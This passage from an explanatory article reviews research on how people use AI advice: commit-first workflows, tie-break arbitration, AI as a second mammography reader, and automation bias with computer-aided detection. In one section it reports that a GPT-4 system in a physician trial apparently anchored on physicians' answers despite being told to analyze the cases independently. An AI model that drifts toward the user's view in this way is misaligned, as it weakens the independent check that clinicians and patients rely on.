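Judging before seeing the AI's advice helped people resist wrong advice in two of the studies. In the face-matching study, it made them worse at resisting wrong advice but better at using correct advice. The difference probably has much to do with the design, since only the face-matching AI stayed silent when it agreed with the person. In another experiment, *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians thought aloud as they made diagnoses and were most accurate when the AI's advice came after their own initial diagnosis. Judging first can therefore help, but it does not reliably lead people to reject wrong advice while accepting correct advice.

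### Laypeople and physicians judging skin conditions

A larger study led by Orson Xu of Columbia University appeared in Nature Medicine on August 4, 2026. Columbia DBMI's summary, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, emphasizes that even physicians became noticeably more likely to defer when they saw the AI's suggestion first. The detailed results in the preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), give weaker support for having people commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's.

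In the study, 623 laypeople judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Separately, 153 primary care physicians listed their top three diagnoses for a wider range of skin conditions. Everyone judged each of 12 images twice. Those in the commit-first groups answered without the AI and then with it. The others answered with the AI and then reconsidered after its output disappeared.

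The order made no significant difference to final accuracy for either laypeople or physicians. The estimated gap was about half a percentage point for laypeople and two points for physicians.

The evidence of greater deference comes from a separate measure, in which Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they gave correct answers only on images that the AI also got right. Showing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential laypeople by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant after adjusting for other differences between participants. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, in those who received explanations written by a language model.

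This measure is a poor guide to physicians' deference because their task was so hard. Without the AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5 percent of the time. If the images the AI got wrong were no harder than the rest, a physician who ignored the AI would still have had about a three in four chance of missing all of them and being classed as deferential. Xu and colleagues describe their results as clear evidence for committing first, and Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, suggests that requiring users to offer a diagnosis first might work better than giving them more detailed explanations. Asking people to commit first may be good advice, but equal final accuracy is not strong evidence for it.

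### A trial of both orders with GPT-4

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2026) compared having the physician judge first with having the AI judge first, using a language model. In December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customized with written instructions but not retrained. The system gave its own analysis, compared it with the physician's, commented on both and invited discussion.

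Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as Google and PubMed. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response, and revised or kept what they had written. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

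| Condition | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians with AI second | 82% |
| Physicians with AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract reports a score of 90 percent for the AI alone, but the results section reports 87 percent. The 90 is a median of 89.5 percent, rounded up, and the 87 is a mean, like the physicians' scores. By mean score, the AI alone was two points ahead of physicians who saw its output first, but the difference was not statistically significant.

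The score for conventional resources came from the initial answers of the group that answered first, so that group's significant improvement to 82 percent includes any benefit from taking a second look.

The three-point difference between the orders was not significant (95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 points in favor of AI second to 7.6 in favor of AI first). The researchers planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, and this difference was significant (interval 1.1 to 16). It was one of several secondary comparisons, which makes a chance result more likely, but it does not support the idea that committing first leads to better decisions.

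The AI's second opinion still helped physicians who had committed. Their scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

### When the AI sees the person's answer

Physicians who answered first may not have received an independent second opinion. GPT-4 had instructions to analyze the case before considering the physician's answers, but it received both together. Everett and colleagues noticed signs in the transcripts that the model was not following these instructions, then examined 58 of its analyses, 29 from each group, covering two of the six cases.

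The researchers compared all 58 analyses with diagnoses that physicians in the commit-first group had written before using the AI. The model's analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3 percent of the sampled cases when it had not seen the physician's answers, and in 48 percent when it had. Next steps overlapped completely in 24 percent of cases without the physician's answers and 52 percent with them.

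The most likely explanation is that the model anchored on the physician's answers despite the instruction to ignore them, perhaps partly because training on human ratings can reward agreement. The check was small, and the researchers had not planned it in advance. The overlap also does not prove that the model's best diagnosis got worse, because the model listed five diagnoses and could include the physician's three alongside its own. Newer models may follow such an instruction better, but a designer would have to test this.

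Even moderate drift towards the person's answer would make an AI much worse at checking. In the earlier example, the person is right 75 percent of the time and the AI 85 percent. The answers they agree on are right about 94 percent of the time, and the AI objects to 85 percent of the person's mistakes. If the AI instead saw the person's answer and adopted it in half of the cases where it would have disagreed, the answers they agree on would be right only about 83 percent of the time, and the AI would object to fewer than half of the person's mistakes.

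The drift also complicates the trial's main comparison. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first got one that their own answers could not have influenced, while most of the others got one that may have moved towards what they had already written. The AI-first group's advantage on final decisions could therefore reflect a better second opinion as well as a greater willingness to use it. Fogliato's study avoided this problem because its AI used only the X-rays.

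### Keeping both opinions independent

Withholding the person's answer from the model is safer than telling the model to ignore it. A workflow that protects both opinions has four steps:

1. The person records an answer, and ideally a level of confidence, where the model cannot read it.
2. The model analyzes the same case in a new session, without the person's answer or any earlier conversation about it.
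3. The software saves both answers, compares them and shows the person where they differ.
4. The person makes the final decision, with both original answers still visible.

The model can analyze the case before, after or while the person works, as long as neither sees the other's answer. If the model finishes early, the person does not have to wait for it. The case file also needs checking, because a referral note that names a suspected diagnosis can influence the model just as pasting in the person's answer can.

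The comparison between the person's answer and the AI's should not depend on the model to start it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the system left out the joint analysis in 10 percent of the cases where the AI gave its opinion second. Ordinary software can start the comparison every time and match simple answers. Comparing free-text diagnoses may need another call to a language model, which should not be able to change either original answer.

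Someone using an ordinary chatbot can do much the same by asking the question in a new conversation before sharing their own answer. When a model reviews a draft, its judgment can't be fully independent because it has to read the draft. But a lawyer could first give the model the facts of the case and ask which issues the document should address, then show it the draft.

### The costs in time and stubbornness

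Committing first took little or no extra time in the two studies that measured it. Radiologists in Fogliato's study averaged 191 seconds per image when they committed first and 189 when they saw the AI immediately. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the averages were 688 and 631 seconds per case, a difference that was not significant. After the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to about a minute and a half and became significant.

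But participants in both studies had to work through every case themselves, even if they saw the AI first. In ordinary practice, part of the appeal of AI is that a person can check its answer instead of producing one, and requiring people to commit first removes that benefit. It can also make the AI seem less useful. Radiologists who committed first found the AI useful for 17 percent of images, compared with 36 percent for those who saw it immediately.

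Stubbornness is the bigger problem when the AI is more accurate than the person. The radiologists who committed first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output, about 5 percent of the answers on which they had disagreed with it. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they also wanted a colleague's opinion less often, 9 percent of the time compared with 22 percent in the other group.

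The more confident people are in their first answer, the less they use the AI's. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 people who had already answered reasoning problems. People adopted the AI's answer 81.8 percent of the time when their initial confidence was lowest and 35.9 percent when it was highest. Keeping a confident answer can be sensible, but more confident people were less likely to switch even after the researchers accounted for whether the person and the AI were right.

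In another of Kokje's face-matching experiments, letting people choose when to see the AI's answer made them no more accurate overall than always showing it. The 80 participants requested the answer for about 27 percent of the pairs. They were more likely to follow advice they had requested, but they missed correct advice when they felt no need to ask.

Having the person answer before seeing the AI's answer makes most sense when the AI's accuracy on the cases at hand is unknown, or when an organization needs a record of what people think without it. When the AI is known to be more accurate than the person, people's reluctance to revise their first answer can waste much of the AI's benefit. Having two independent answers is still valuable, but the person who gave one of them may not be the best judge of which is right.

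## Combining independent judgments instead of giving advice

If the person who answered first is a poor judge of the AI's objection, someone else can decide. Breast screening programs already handle disagreements between people this way. Two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests (double reading), and a third reader or a small panel settles their disagreements (arbitration). Some centers also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall.

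In double reading, the second judgment is not always independent of the first. At four of the five UK screening services studied in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), the second reader could see the first reader's decision. An AI that receives only the images cannot be influenced by that decision.

Other fields can use the same structure. In the method Berger and colleagues call the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Nobody has to weigh the AI's advice against an answer they have already given.

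### The arithmetic of a tie-break

Suppose again that a task has two possible answers and that errors are independent. Both people are right with probability pH, and the AI with probability pAI. Then:

accuracy with a tie-breaker = pH·pAI + pH(1−pAI)·pH + (1−pH)pAI·pH

The first term covers cases that the first person and the AI both get right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the tie-breaker sides with that one. Cases that both get wrong contribute nothing, because the person and the AI agree and the tie-breaker doesn't review them.

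With pH at 0.75 and pAI at 0.85, the terms are 0.638, 0.084 and 0.159, which sum to about 0.88. The AI alone scores 0.85, and a person who responds to advice at the average rates scores 0.80. The first person and the AI disagree in 32.5 percent of cases, so the method needs about 1.33 people per case. A majority vote of three such people would score 0.84 and need about 2.4 people per case, even if the third voted only when the first two disagreed.

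The method overrules the AI only when two people independently give the opposite answer. Two people who are each right 75 percent of the time are right in 90 percent of the cases where they agree. An AI that is right more than 90 percent of the time will therefore do better alone. For example, if the AI is right 95 percent of the time, adding the two people would lower accuracy to about 92 percent.

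Shared errors lower accuracy much sooner. If the first person and the AI are both wrong on 10 percent of cases instead of about 4 percent, accuracy drops from 0.88 to 0.85, which is no better than the AI alone. It would drop further if the tie-breaker were right on fewer than 75 percent of disputed cases.

### Results from ten datasets

Berger and colleagues compared the method with ordinary AI advice using ten existing datasets, which contain 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths in colonoscopy videos, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. For each case, the researchers formed every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI. Whenever the first person in a pair disagreed with the AI, the second person's answer became final.

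The tie-break method was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, averaging 4.45. It needed a tie-breaker in 22 percent of cases for book reviews and up to 49 percent for fake hotel reviews. In five of the datasets, the same people had judged the same cases with and without advice. In those five, the tie-break method improved on advice the most, by 8 points, for the third of people who were least accurate on their own, and by 1.9 points for the most accurate third.

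In the datasets that also included AI advice with explanations, the tie-break method beat that advice in 11 of 16 comparisons and lost in three. All three losses were on the hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51 percent of the time, so a tie-breaker was hardly better than chance.

The table shows what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed. The counts per 1,000 cases were calculated from the published percentages.

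| Type of conflict | Conflicts per 1,000 cases | Advised person ends up right | Tie-breaker is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 210 | 71 (34%) | 149 (71%) |
| AI wrong, first person right | 130 | 104 (80%) | 61 (47%) |
| All conflicts | 340 | 175 | 210 |

People who received the AI's advice mostly kept their first answer, whether or not the AI was right. This helped them when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right in most disagreements. Tie-breakers had no earlier answer to defend, so they sided with a correct AI about twice as often as advised people did. They did badly when the AI was wrong, probably because the cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too.

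The tie-break method was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. The method was more accurate on average because the AI was right 77 percent of the time. If an AI's rare errors were also its most harmful ones, the method could improve accuracy and still do more harm than advice.

Berger and colleagues attribute the weakness of advice partly to people's difficulty telling right advice from wrong. But the tie-breakers' average rates suggest that they were hardly better at it. The usual measure of this ability, d′, converts the rates of siding with the AI when it is right and when it is wrong to positions on a normal curve and takes the difference, so zero means no ability to tell the two apart. d′ was about 0.43 for the people who received advice and 0.48 for the tie-breakers, who sided with the AI 53 percent of the time when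 it was wrong. By this rough calculation, the method helps mainly by letting the AI's answer prevail more often.

If so, using the AI alone might work even better. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on six datasets, some of which overlap with the ten. The method beat a majority vote of three people in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgments. But the AI alone beat the method in all six, largely because people's errors overlapped with each other's and with the AI's. With 10 percent shared errors and the tie-breakers' actual success rates, the method's accuracy in the earlier example is 0.83, compared with 0.79 for advice and 0.85 for the AI alone.

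The researchers calculated all these results from existing data and did not test the method in a live workflow. The people whose answers they used as tie-breaks did not know that a case was in dispute. A real tie-breaker would know and might look more carefully, while the first person might become careless if they expected the AI to catch mistakes. The tie-break method also had an advantage in the comparison because it used more labor than advice, which needs only one person per case.

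### AI as the second reader of mammograms

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested the method with real arbitration. They used the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centers to compare the original pair of readers with the first reader paired with a Google AI system. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the 8,732 cases that required it under either arrangement. The researchers knew which women had been diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, so they could check whether the AI would have led to earlier detection.

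The final results were almost the same. Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the readers recalled, was 49.2 percent with the AI and 48.0 percent with two human readers. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom they did not recall, was 96.8 percent with the AI and 96.5 percent with two human readers. Sensitivity looks low because the researchers also counted cancers that doctors found only after the screening.

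Before arbitration, the AI seemed likely to get many cancers diagnosed earlier. The table shows the share of later-diagnosed cancers for which at least one reader wanted to recall the woman, and the share for which she was still recalled after arbitration.

| When doctors found the cancer | Before arbitration: two people | Before arbitration: person and AI | After arbitration: two people | After arbitration: person and AI |
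|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between screenings | 15.4% | 32.4% | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| At the next screening | 12.8% | 34.0% | 5.5% | 8.1% |

The arbiters correctly rejected about 2,300 of the AI's false alarms, but they also rejected its recall for 93 women who did have cancer. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of these women. In 36 of the 84, the arbiters had good reason to reject the recall, because the AI had marked only the wrong place. But in 44, the AI had marked the cancer correctly in at least one view, and in 24 of those 44 it had made no other marks.

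Kelly and colleagues had estimated that using the same AI as the second reader would increase cancer detection by 18 to 20 percent before arbitration. In Warren's study, detection after arbitration was 7.8 per 1,000 women with the AI and 7.6 without, but the difference was not significant. The arbiters looked at the mammograms first, then saw the AI's marks and the first reader's opinion before deciding. People therefore still had to weigh the AI's advice, but the arbiters did this instead of the first reader.

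Two prospective screening studies showed radiologists the AI's results only after they had finished their own readings. In one, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), the AI acted as a third reader for 15,356 women in Germany. Double reading by radiologists found 105 cancers, and the AI led to ten more being found. But the number of cases needing a consensus meeting rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and recalls rose from 689 to 838. The AI also missed 13 cancers, including four of an aggressive type. Lehnen and colleagues estimated that one radiologist and the AI would have found about 110 of the 115 cancers, not significantly more than two radiologists found.

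de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, studied 10,889 women in Aberdeen, Scotland. The AI wanted to recall 1,345 women whom routine double reading had cleared. Further human review led to 55 recalls and 11 additional cancer diagnoses. The researchers only simulated the AI as a second reader. In one version, the AI replaced the second person only when it agreed with the first reader that no recall was necessary. This would have found every cancer that routine screening found and reduced the reading workload by 37 percent.

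An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, compared one radiologist plus AI with two radiologists in 2023. According to de Vries and colleagues, the radiologist with AI found 4 percent more cancers and recalled 4 percent fewer women. ScreenTrustCAD's senior author, Fredrik Strand, told AuntMinnie that another Swedish study, MASAI, had used AI in a "slightly different" way, but the difference is large when it comes to independence.

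### What the MASAI trial can show

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of thirteen publications, distinguishes among AI that reads mammograms independently, AI that decides how many people will read each one, and AI that marks up the image for them. MASAI, a randomized trial of nearly 106,000 women, combined the last two. The AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists according to risk and helped them detect suspicious areas. The control group had standard double reading without AI.

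*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which is 12 percent lower, but the confidence interval runs from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. AI-supported screening therefore met the trial's standard for being no worse, but the trial did not establish a reduction. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI (80.5 percent versus 73.8 percent), and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

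These results are good, and the radiologists could use the AI's findings while they read, so AI can clearly help without independent readings. But MASAI changed both the number of readers and the information they had, so it can't show what either change contributed. It also had no group in which an AI and a radiologist read separately. The German study used an AI with the same algorithm, according to its manufacturer, and found more cancers while keeping the radiologists' readings independent. The two studies can't show which approach is better, because their countries, procedures and follow-up periods differed.

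A direct test would use the same AI and the same number of radiologists, and randomly vary whether the radiologists saw the AI's marks immediately or only after recording a decision. Hall (2026) notes in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that MASAI also covered only one AI system, one make of mammography equipment and one round of screening at four Swedish sites.

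### Should the tie-breaker know which opinion is the AI's?

Knowing that an opinion came from an AI may lead people to reject it or to examine it more carefully. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mammograms from 220 women. Four radiologists reviewed marks made by either an AI or another radiologist, and they knew the source in a random half of the cases. They corrected the first reader's mistake in 19.1 percent of cases when they knew the source and 13.6 percent when they did not.

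The radiologists also had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after an AI's reading as after a human's, once the researchers accounted for whether the first reading was correct. This may partly reflect the kinds of mistakes the AI made. It often flagged large, harmless calcium deposits, and the radiologists corrected 63 percent of those false alarms. They corrected only 21 percent of its false alarms about benign masses, and they dismissed 13 of its correct findings. Overall accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8 percent, compared with 85.0 percent when a human did) because the AI raised more false alarms than the human readers.

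Warren's arbiters always knew which opinion came from the AI. The study had no comparison group that did not know, so it cannot show whether this knowledge led them to dismiss correct findings. In a survey, about half of the readers said they found the AI unreliable when earlier mammograms were available, because it did not analyze them. This is a sensible reason for doubt, and an arbiter who did not know the source could not have used it.

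Hiding both opinions would keep the tie-breaker's judgment independent, but the tie-breaker could then miss a cancer that people tend to overlook. In Aberdeen, two readers had failed to recall the 11 women whose cancers the AI helped find, and four of these cases had also gone through arbitration. Another person looking at the same images without the AI's marks might well have missed those cancers too. One compromise is for the tie-breaker to record a judgment before seeing the marks and then be free to revise it, which would also show how often the marks change their judgment.

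### Dividing the work, and who answers for mistakes

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research propose separating the roles of AI and radiologists more completely. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three versions. In one, the AI prepares the patient's history and the radiologist interprets the scan. In another, the radiologist interprets the scan first and the AI drafts the report. In the third, some cases go to the AI, some to a radiologist and the rest to both. Their reason, quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*, is that merging the two efforts can lead to "automation neglect and automation bias."

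Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists combined AI predictions with their own judgments badly, and they recommended an approach that resembles allocating cases. Allocation avoids that problem, but it removes the second opinion from every case that only the clinician or only the AI reads. An AI that prepares the history can still influence the diagnosis if it leaves out a symptom. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programs that measure accuracy and patient outcomes in real clinics.

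Keeping two opinions on every case adds more work in some settings than in others. In screening, the AI replaces a reader the program already pays for. Warren and colleagues found that it reduced human readings by 46 percent but increased arbitrations by 53 percent. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, total reading time would still fall by 36 percent at one center and 44 percent at the other. The extra work may not fall to the people who save time, since some UK services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* found that replacing one reader would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload in Norway, because each reading takes less than a minute and radiologists have many other duties.

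A tie-breaker adds expense where one doctor normally decides alone, but it may be worth it if senior doctors review only the disagreements. In the five datasets that Berger and colleagues used to compare people by accuracy, accuracy for the least accurate third was 17 points higher when someone from the most accurate third broke ties than when they received advice.

Agreement on a wrong answer is harder to deal with because it ends the process. With independent errors, the person and the AI in the earlier example would be wrong in about 6 percent of the cases on which they agreed. With 10 percent shared errors, that would rise to one in eight. Berger and colleagues point out that at least one person always approves the final decision, which keeps someone accountable. But that person may be solely accountable for an error that a second human reader once had a chance to catch. The UK's National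 Health Service still requires two human readers for breast screening, according to Kelly and colleagues.

A hospital can look for errors that the clinician and the AI share by having another person review a random sample of the cases on which they agreed. Otherwise, it has to wait for the outcomes. In cancer screening, a missed tumor usually becomes apparent eventually, but a court that wrongly refuses someone bail may never learn that the person would have stayed out of trouble.

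## What people infer when the checker raises no objection

Many checkers produce a message only when they detect a possible fault. If a prescribing program gives no warning, its silence suggests to the doctor that it checked the prescription and found nothing wrong. This inference is usually correct, so people keep making it, as the students in Skitka's study did when they missed events that their aid had not announced.

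### Why it pays to relax

Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases contain a fault, and a checker flags 90 percent of the faulty cases and 5 percent of the sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | All | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 49.5 | 58.5 | 15% |
| Not flagged | 1 | 940.5 | 941.5 | 0.1% |

Most flags are false alarms, even though the checker is fairly accurate, because sound cases greatly outnumber faulty ones. For the same reason, the absence of a flag is very good evidence that a case is sound, lowering the chance of a fault from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940.

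A person who searches 1,000 cases unaided and finds 8 of the 10 faults has searched 125 cases for each fault found. The checker flags 9 of the faults, so with its help the same person could ignore every unflagged case and still find up to 9. Searching the unflagged cases as carefully as before would find the tenth fault at most 80 percent of the time, which is nearly 1,200 searches per fault found. People who are short of time have better uses for it, but then nobody looks for the tenth fault, and nothing at the time shows that it was missed.

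People search less well when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when 1 percent did. Faults are about nine times rarer in the cases a checker passes than they were before checking, so people may search those cases less well even if they don't particularly trust the checker.

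### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) programs, which US regulators approved in 1998, mark areas of a mammogram that may contain cancer. An early evaluation of one program, R2 ImageChecker, found that it marked about 90 percent of cancers but placed an average of two marks per case. Readers had to dismiss most of the marks, so a mammogram with none stood out.

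In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 British readers 60 cases with ImageChecker's marks. Thirty of the cases were cancers, including 20 chosen because the program had missed them. Nine of these had no marks, and eleven had marks only in the wrong place. The readers found so few of the missed cancers that the researchers recruited 19 others to read the same cases without the marks. The table shows how often each group made the right decision.

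| Type of case | Number | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, marked | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The group with CAD recalled fewer women in every row, even when the program had marked the cancer correctly. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, so part of the gap may come from the CAD group being more reluctant to recall anyone. But the gap was widest, at 25 points, for cancers with no marks, and it was still 21 points after the researchers excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on the images.

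Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may have searched an unmarked mammogram less thoroughly, or they may have noticed something ambiguous and taken the missing mark as evidence that it was harmless. Treating a missing mark as evidence goes beyond the program's purpose, which was to draw attention to areas, not to classify them. The researchers also concede that trusting the absence of marks could be rational, given how many false marks the program produced.

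The readers did not reliably notice how poorly the program was doing. All of them had used it in an earlier trial, in which it missed about 30 percent of cancers. This time it missed two thirds. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful because fewer were distracting.

The earlier trial had found that CAD made no significant difference to readers on average. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalyzed its data from 50 readers and found opposite effects in different groups. Among the 44 less skilled readers, CAD raised the share of easier cancers found by 1.6 percentage points, and the program had marked most of those cancers. Among the six most skilled readers, it lowered the share of the hardest cancers found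 by 14.5 points. The second estimate comes from an exploratory analysis of very few readers, but it fits the idea that becoming less vigilant does the most harm to detection among readers who are best at finding what the program misses.

CAD spread widely before anyone had shown that it helped in ordinary practice. In 2007, Fenton and colleagues published a study of 222,135 women screened at 43 US facilities, seven of which introduced CAD during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent and biopsies rose by about a fifth, while the number of cancers found barely changed. The National Cancer Institute reported the researchers' estimate that for each additional cancer diagnosed because of CAD, 156 women were recalled unnecessarily and 14 had unnecessary biopsies.

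The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2007) replied that accuracy had fallen because of false alarms, not because radiologists found fewer cancers. It also objected that the study could not show how many cancers radiologists would have missed without CAD. Both points are fair, and Fenton's results are evidence that unnecessary marks did harm but leave open whether missing marks did too.

*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reports that a large 2015 study by Lehman and colleagues found no improvement in sensitivity, specificity or cancer detection with computer-aided detection (CAD). By then, CAD cost an estimated $400 million or more a year. Gains on marked cancers and losses on unmarked ones may have roughly cancelled out, but radiologists could also have mostly ignored the marks.

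### Where radiologists look when AI finds nothing

Current AI is much more accurate than those programs, so an unmarked image is stronger evidence of health. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, Radiology, July 2026) tested how readers respond when that evidence is misleading. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas and scored them from 0 to 100.

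The readers' median sensitivity on 14 cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. Their specificity on 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged rose from 21 to 39 percent.

Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes the second result as a sign that radiologists handle false alarms well. That seems generous, because even with the AI they wanted to recall about 61 percent of these healthy women. Radiologists recalled fewer women in the second session, whether or not the women had cancer. The same pattern would appear if they had simply become more cautious about recalling anyone. Because everyone read without AI first, the study cannot fully separate the AI's effect from other changes between the sessions.

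The eye tracking gives some reason to think the AI was responsible. Readers' eye movements changed only on cases that the AI got wrong, whereas a general change of habit should have affected every case. The AI's scores may also explain why false alarms reassured people. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious without AI and only two with it. The AI had marked three areas, but with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Readers may treat a mark with a low score much as they would treat no mark.

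The changes in eye movements were small. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Fixations also became slightly shorter, on the missed cancers according to AuntMinnie but on the false alarms according to the researchers' abstract. The 6 percent drop in the fixation rate seems too small to explain why readers found so many fewer cancers. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless, which is Alberdi's second explanation.

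The size of the effect in the test cannot be applied directly to ordinary screening. Two thirds of the women in the test had cancer, and the AI missed 35 percent of those cancers. In ordinary screening, fewer than 1 in 100 women have cancer. Readers might do worse there, because cancers are harder to find when they are rare, or better, because a patient's health is at stake. Even a fall in detection as large as Taib's would matter only when the AI missed a cancer, which seldom happens. In the example of 1,000 cases, the fall would apply only to the one hidden fault, so the person would find about a third of a fault fewer on average. If flags raised the person's detection of the other nine by just four percentage points, the person would still find more faults with the checker than without it.

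The other major eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), shows the benefit of AI support. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, with and without AI. With AI, their gaze covered 9.5 percent of the breast instead of 11.1 percent, and rested on lesions for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Their overall accuracy in ranking cancers above healthy cases, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Reading time did not change significantly.

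Gommers said in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that low scores probably reassured radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. Taib's readers may have done the same. Looking less at areas the AI has not marked is efficient if the AI is right about them, but Taib and colleagues chose many cases in which it was wrong.

A week after Taib's paper, *Radiology* published a study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, argues that the person using the AI explains the contrast. The choice of cases is a simpler explanation, at least for Taib and Gommers. With AI, the same radiologist with the same habits could do better on average but worse on the cases the AI misses.

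### False alarms and misses

Researchers who study alarms distinguish how people respond when an alarm sounds from how they respond when it doesn't. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) calls the first compliance and the second reliance, using "reliance" in a narrower sense than usual. False alarms damage compliance, because people who have heard many of them respond slowly or not at all. When people know that the alarm can miss problems, they rely on it less and go back to watching the instruments themselves.

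An alarm that people trust completely when it is silent suits a pilot better than a radiologist asked to give a second opinion. Having to watch the instruments again distracts the pilot from flying the aircraft, but examining the unmarked parts of the image is the radiologist's job.

Designers usually set alarms to go off easily, since a miss tends to do more harm than a false alarm. Wickens and Colcombe tested this with student pilots, who kept a cursor on target while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment the alarm made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in 80 events, and in another 16 false alarms and 4 misses. With the more easily triggered alarm, pilots were less ready to comply, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked the target better. But more than half of the events were real conflicts, so most alarms were still correct. When only 1 case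 in 100 is faulty, most alarms are false even if the checker is good.

Wickens and Colcombe cite earlier research that put the minimum reliability for a useful aid at about 75 percent. Below this, people may keep depending on an aid even though they would perform better without it. The limit needs care when faults are rare, because a program that never flagged anything would be right in 99 percent of the 1,000 cases. In the experiments' mix of events, 75 percent reliability corresponds to a d′ of about 1.35, for example an aid that detects 75 percent of faults and flags 25 percent of sound cases. In the 1,000 cases, such an aid would flag 255, of which only 3 percent would be faulty, and would miss two or three faults. The checker in the original example has a d′ of about 2.9.

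In medicine, the effect of too many warnings is called alert fatigue. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug-safety alerts. A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are careless. If only 15 percent of alerts are real, a doctor with perfect judgment would override 85 percent of all alerts, and a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would override 100 percent. To tell the two apart, a hospital has to check whether they overrode the real alerts.

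### Designs that change the meaning of silence

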